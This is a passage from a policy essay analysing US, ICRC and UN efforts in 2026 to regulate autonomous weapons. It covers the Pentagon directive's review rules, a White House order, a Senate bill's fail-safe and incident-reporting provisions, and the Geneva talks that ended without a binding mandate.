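| A jammer disables enemy drones by itself | No | It uses no lethal or physical force |
| A drone searches for launchers after losing its link | Yes | It chooses targets, and nobody supervises it |

The exemption for defensive weapons makes sense because a crew may have only seconds to respond to an attack. But Patriot batteries defending against such attacks shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. A Patriot battery with a supervising crew would probably qualify for the exemption today, so one of the few types of weapon with a public record of such mistakes would skip senior review. One counterargument is that Patriot's problems came largely from training, communications and settings, which a review in Washington might not have found.

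A weapon needs a new review if its software, mission, surroundings, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from what officials approved. A drone approved for the desert would probably need one before a unit sent it into a town. It is less clear when weekly software updates add up to a substantial change, because each update may be small even if the tenth version behaves very differently from the first.

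The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The directive sets no time limit on this waiver, but it does not provide for waiving the tests. The board that Hegseth set up in January may still be able to waive them, because it can waive requirements not fixed by statute, and the directive is a policy rather than a law.

Critics object that a standard as vague as "appropriate" lets the Pentagon approve almost anything. The best reply is that no single fixed rule would suit both a ship under missile attack and a drone over a town. Requiring a person to approve every shot would leave the ship defenceless, but a rule loose enough for the ship would be too loose for the drone. The directive could address this by setting different standards for different weapons, instead of using one undefined word for all of them.

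### Targeting doctrine and the White House order

The directive covers only weapons, so it does not apply to decision-support systems such as Maven. Staff who use these systems follow targeting doctrine, the military's guidance on how to choose and check targets. The revised joint doctrine of April 2026, which Bloomberg reported in June, allows more use of AI in targeting. Since Maven supported almost all of the strikes on Iran, that revision could affect more attacks than any change in the directive. A person using such a system still makes the decision but may check very little, as the reported 20-second approvals in Gaza suggest.

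*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June. The White House ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. An annual review could help the rules keep up with AI, but it also gives each administration a regular occasion to loosen them.

The new version has to fit a policy that military AI be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". Nobody can monitor or correct a drone that has lost its link. A strict reading of the definition would therefore rule out letting such a drone search for targets, while a looser reading would count limits set before launch as control. Lawyers also disagree about whether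 such limits count. The White House did not choose between these readings, and in the same document it told agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also called for a test range for national security AI, if Congress provides the money.

Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for the use of AI. Nguyen and Horowitz point out in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that this places accountability in the military chain of command and not with outside regulators. Commanders know the operation and can change orders at once. But this arrangement also means that the military investigates itself, and by late October it had still not published its inquiry into the Minab strike.

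The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December, three months after the deadline. Just Security described the update as pending in late July. Officials may have issued new rules without releasing them, so the public cannot be sure that the 2023 text is still in force. Michael Horowitz, who worked on that text at the Pentagon and co-wrote the study of automation bias described earlier, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about a revision, because the military wants reliable weapons. The military does have that incentive, but it did not lead anyone to fix the encrypted IFF that had performed poorly in exercises before 2003. Horowitz also thinks it would be useful for Congress to write the central role of human judgment into law.

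### The Senate committee's bill

On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would do some of this. Liang reports that the committee supports autonomous weapons and wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them. But the draft would also turn the directive's review process into law, so a board that can waive only non-statutory requirements could not waive it.

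The bill gives more detail than the directive about what human judgment involves. It requires that people be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene in or end its attacks. The weapon must have fail-safes that allow manual control, send its controllers enough information to monitor it, and keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets. Those records could help investigators learn why a drone attacked a bus, if somebody recovers them or the drone transmits them before it explodes.

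These rules are hard to apply to a jammed drone, because a switch for manual control is useless without a link. If the law required only that designers install the switch, it would change little about how a jammed drone operates. Requiring manual control to work throughout an attack would prevent the drone from searching on its own. It might also make terminal guidance legally doubtful, since that continues toward a target after the pilot loses contact. Congress would need to specify which requirement it meant. NOTUS similarly criticizes the bill for not spelling out what appropriate human judgment looks like.

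The committee would also set up an incident repository covering failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This provision is less prominent but may be more useful for learning about unforeseen situations. Near misses are especially useful because they are usually more common than disasters and reveal some of the same faults. For example, a record of every time a Patriot crew almost fired at a friendly aircraft would have shown how often the system's criteria were wrong before anyone died. However, units may not report their own mistakes, especially if commanders punish those who do. The repository would also miss any mistaken attack that happened out of sight and was never discovered.

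The bill also includes test criteria and makes the Pentagon's independent testing office responsible for checking that the weapons work in realistic conditions. The administration had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The committee would also prohibit autonomous systems and AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The House committee's shorter version tells the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, but leaves most of the details to the department. The argument for this approach is that technology changes faster than Congress can amend a law. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on AI can be out of date after six months. This is a good reason to keep sensor requirements out of a statute, but a duty to record near misses would not become outdated as quickly.

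The bill does not appear to have become law by early December. It includes the proposed robotics command, which Congress might still not create, according to the Pentagon memo of 30 November that Vincent describes. Even if the bill passes, the House and Senate may agree on a text without the fail-safes or the repository.

### The Red Cross's proposal

The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that target people directly. For all others, it would limit the types of target and the area, duration, situations and scale of use. These rules would still allow a ship's missile defences and possibly the 15-minute search of the valley.

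Unpredictability is hard to define because every weapon sometimes behaves in ways its users did not expect. In August the ICRC supported a set of elements drafted by a UN expert group and called for countries to use them as a basis for negotiating a treaty. One element would prohibit weapons whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit as existing law requires. Even after testing a drone thousands of times, an army knows what to expect only in conditions like those it tested. A prohibition on unpredictable weapons would therefore mainly limit where armies may use them, since the same drone could be predictable in open desert and unpredictable in a town.

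The ban on autonomous weapons that target people would go further than current law. It would rule out Ronald Arkin's sentry robot, even in a zone that civilians never enter, and it would disadvantage an army short of soldiers more than one with plenty. The ICRC replies that such weapons would endanger people who are surrendering or wounded, and that police forces, armed groups and criminals could acquire them too. Under the ban, an army could still attack soldiers with drones whose pilots choose each target. This makes the ban easier to accept while the links between pilots and drones work, but a greater disadvantage under heavy jamming.

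Another objection is that outsiders could not check whether countries were complying. An inspector who examined a drone could not tell whether its software would wait for a pilot in the next battle, because engineers could change that setting in an update. The ICRC's documents do not solve this problem. In them, the ICRC mainly argues that clear rules would guide developers and spread common standards. This can happen without inspections, but it depends on governments wanting to comply.

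The ICRC points to the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which countries agreed on before such weapons were in wide use. The comparison with autonomous weapons is encouraging but imperfect. Armies had other ways to do what blinding lasers did, whereas Ukraine and Russia are both turning to autonomy because jamming stops their ordinary drones. The ICRC also observes that the most technologically advanced recent wars have brought widespread devastation rather than better outcomes for civilians. This is a good reason to doubt promises of cleaner war, but it does not separate the effects of the technology from those of commanders' orders.

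### The talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 128-party treaty that restricts or bans particular weapons. Decisions require consensus, so any party can block them. From 2024 to 2026, the expert group whose draft the ICRC supported spent 30 days of formal meetings on possible elements of an agreement. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that on the last day, 4 September 2026, opposition from the two countries made diplomats doubt that the group would adopt its report. The group adopted it that day.

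The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records the chairman's summary of elements that include a description of lethal autonomous weapons, a requirement for human judgment and control, and measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. Under these elements, people must be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. That requirement is close to a rule about unforeseen situations, but the group did not decide whether any of the elements should be binding. Austria's delegate complained that a few countries had forced the removal of important paragraphs at the last minute.

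At the same meeting, Russia argued that existing law fully covers these weapons and said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It called human control important but wanted each country to decide what form that control takes. Russia also argued that autonomous weapons could make attacks comply better with the law. Arkin's argument is similar and has the same weakness, because nobody has published error rates for people and machines in unfamiliar conditions.

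The United States also mostly prefers to let each country set its own controls within existing law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. This approach lets a country adapt its rules to its own weapons, but 128 countries could each define adequate human control differently. Austria warned that such differences could undermine international law.

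Britain has long argued that existing law is sufficient. It welcomed the expert group's report but did not join the 50 countries, including France and Germany, that called in October for a strict mandate to negotiate. Its military policy requires "appropriate human oversight", and a related document refers to "meaningful human control" through involvement that suits the context, according to The Cove. These phrases sound stronger than the American one, but they also leave officials to judge what is appropriate in each case.

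China told the meeting that it supports developing rules within the convention, and called for a mandate that everyone could accept. In a 2022 paper, it had proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described by five characteristics: they are lethal, operate without any human control, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn by themselves in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, the ban would cover almost nothing an army would want to build. For example, it would not cover a jammed drone with a 15-minute timer, because the timer stops the drone. China could therefore support rules without supporting the limits that the ICRC wants.

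The review conference in November had to decide what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. About 100 countries supported such rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text became weaker during the final night. Løvold works for an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, but his account of the wording fits the result. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft proposed only to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly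 objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone.

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement". The strongest argument for working by consensus is that it keeps the main military powers in the same discussion, but it also lets any of them block a binding result again in 2028.

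Løvold thinks countries wanting strict rules should now pursue them outside the CCW. They could then agree on a treaty without Russia's consent, as countries did when they banned landmines in 1997. But Russia and the United States could stay out, and the treaty would then not bind two of the armies most likely to use autonomous weapons. Members might also leave when they felt threatened. ThePrint, an Indian news site, notes that European countries have recently withdrawn from the landmine ban because of the threat from Russia. Still, limits in a treaty can be harder to drop in a crisis than limits in a national policy. Members of the landmine ban must give six months' notice before leaving, and a country at war when that period ends remains bound until the war is over.
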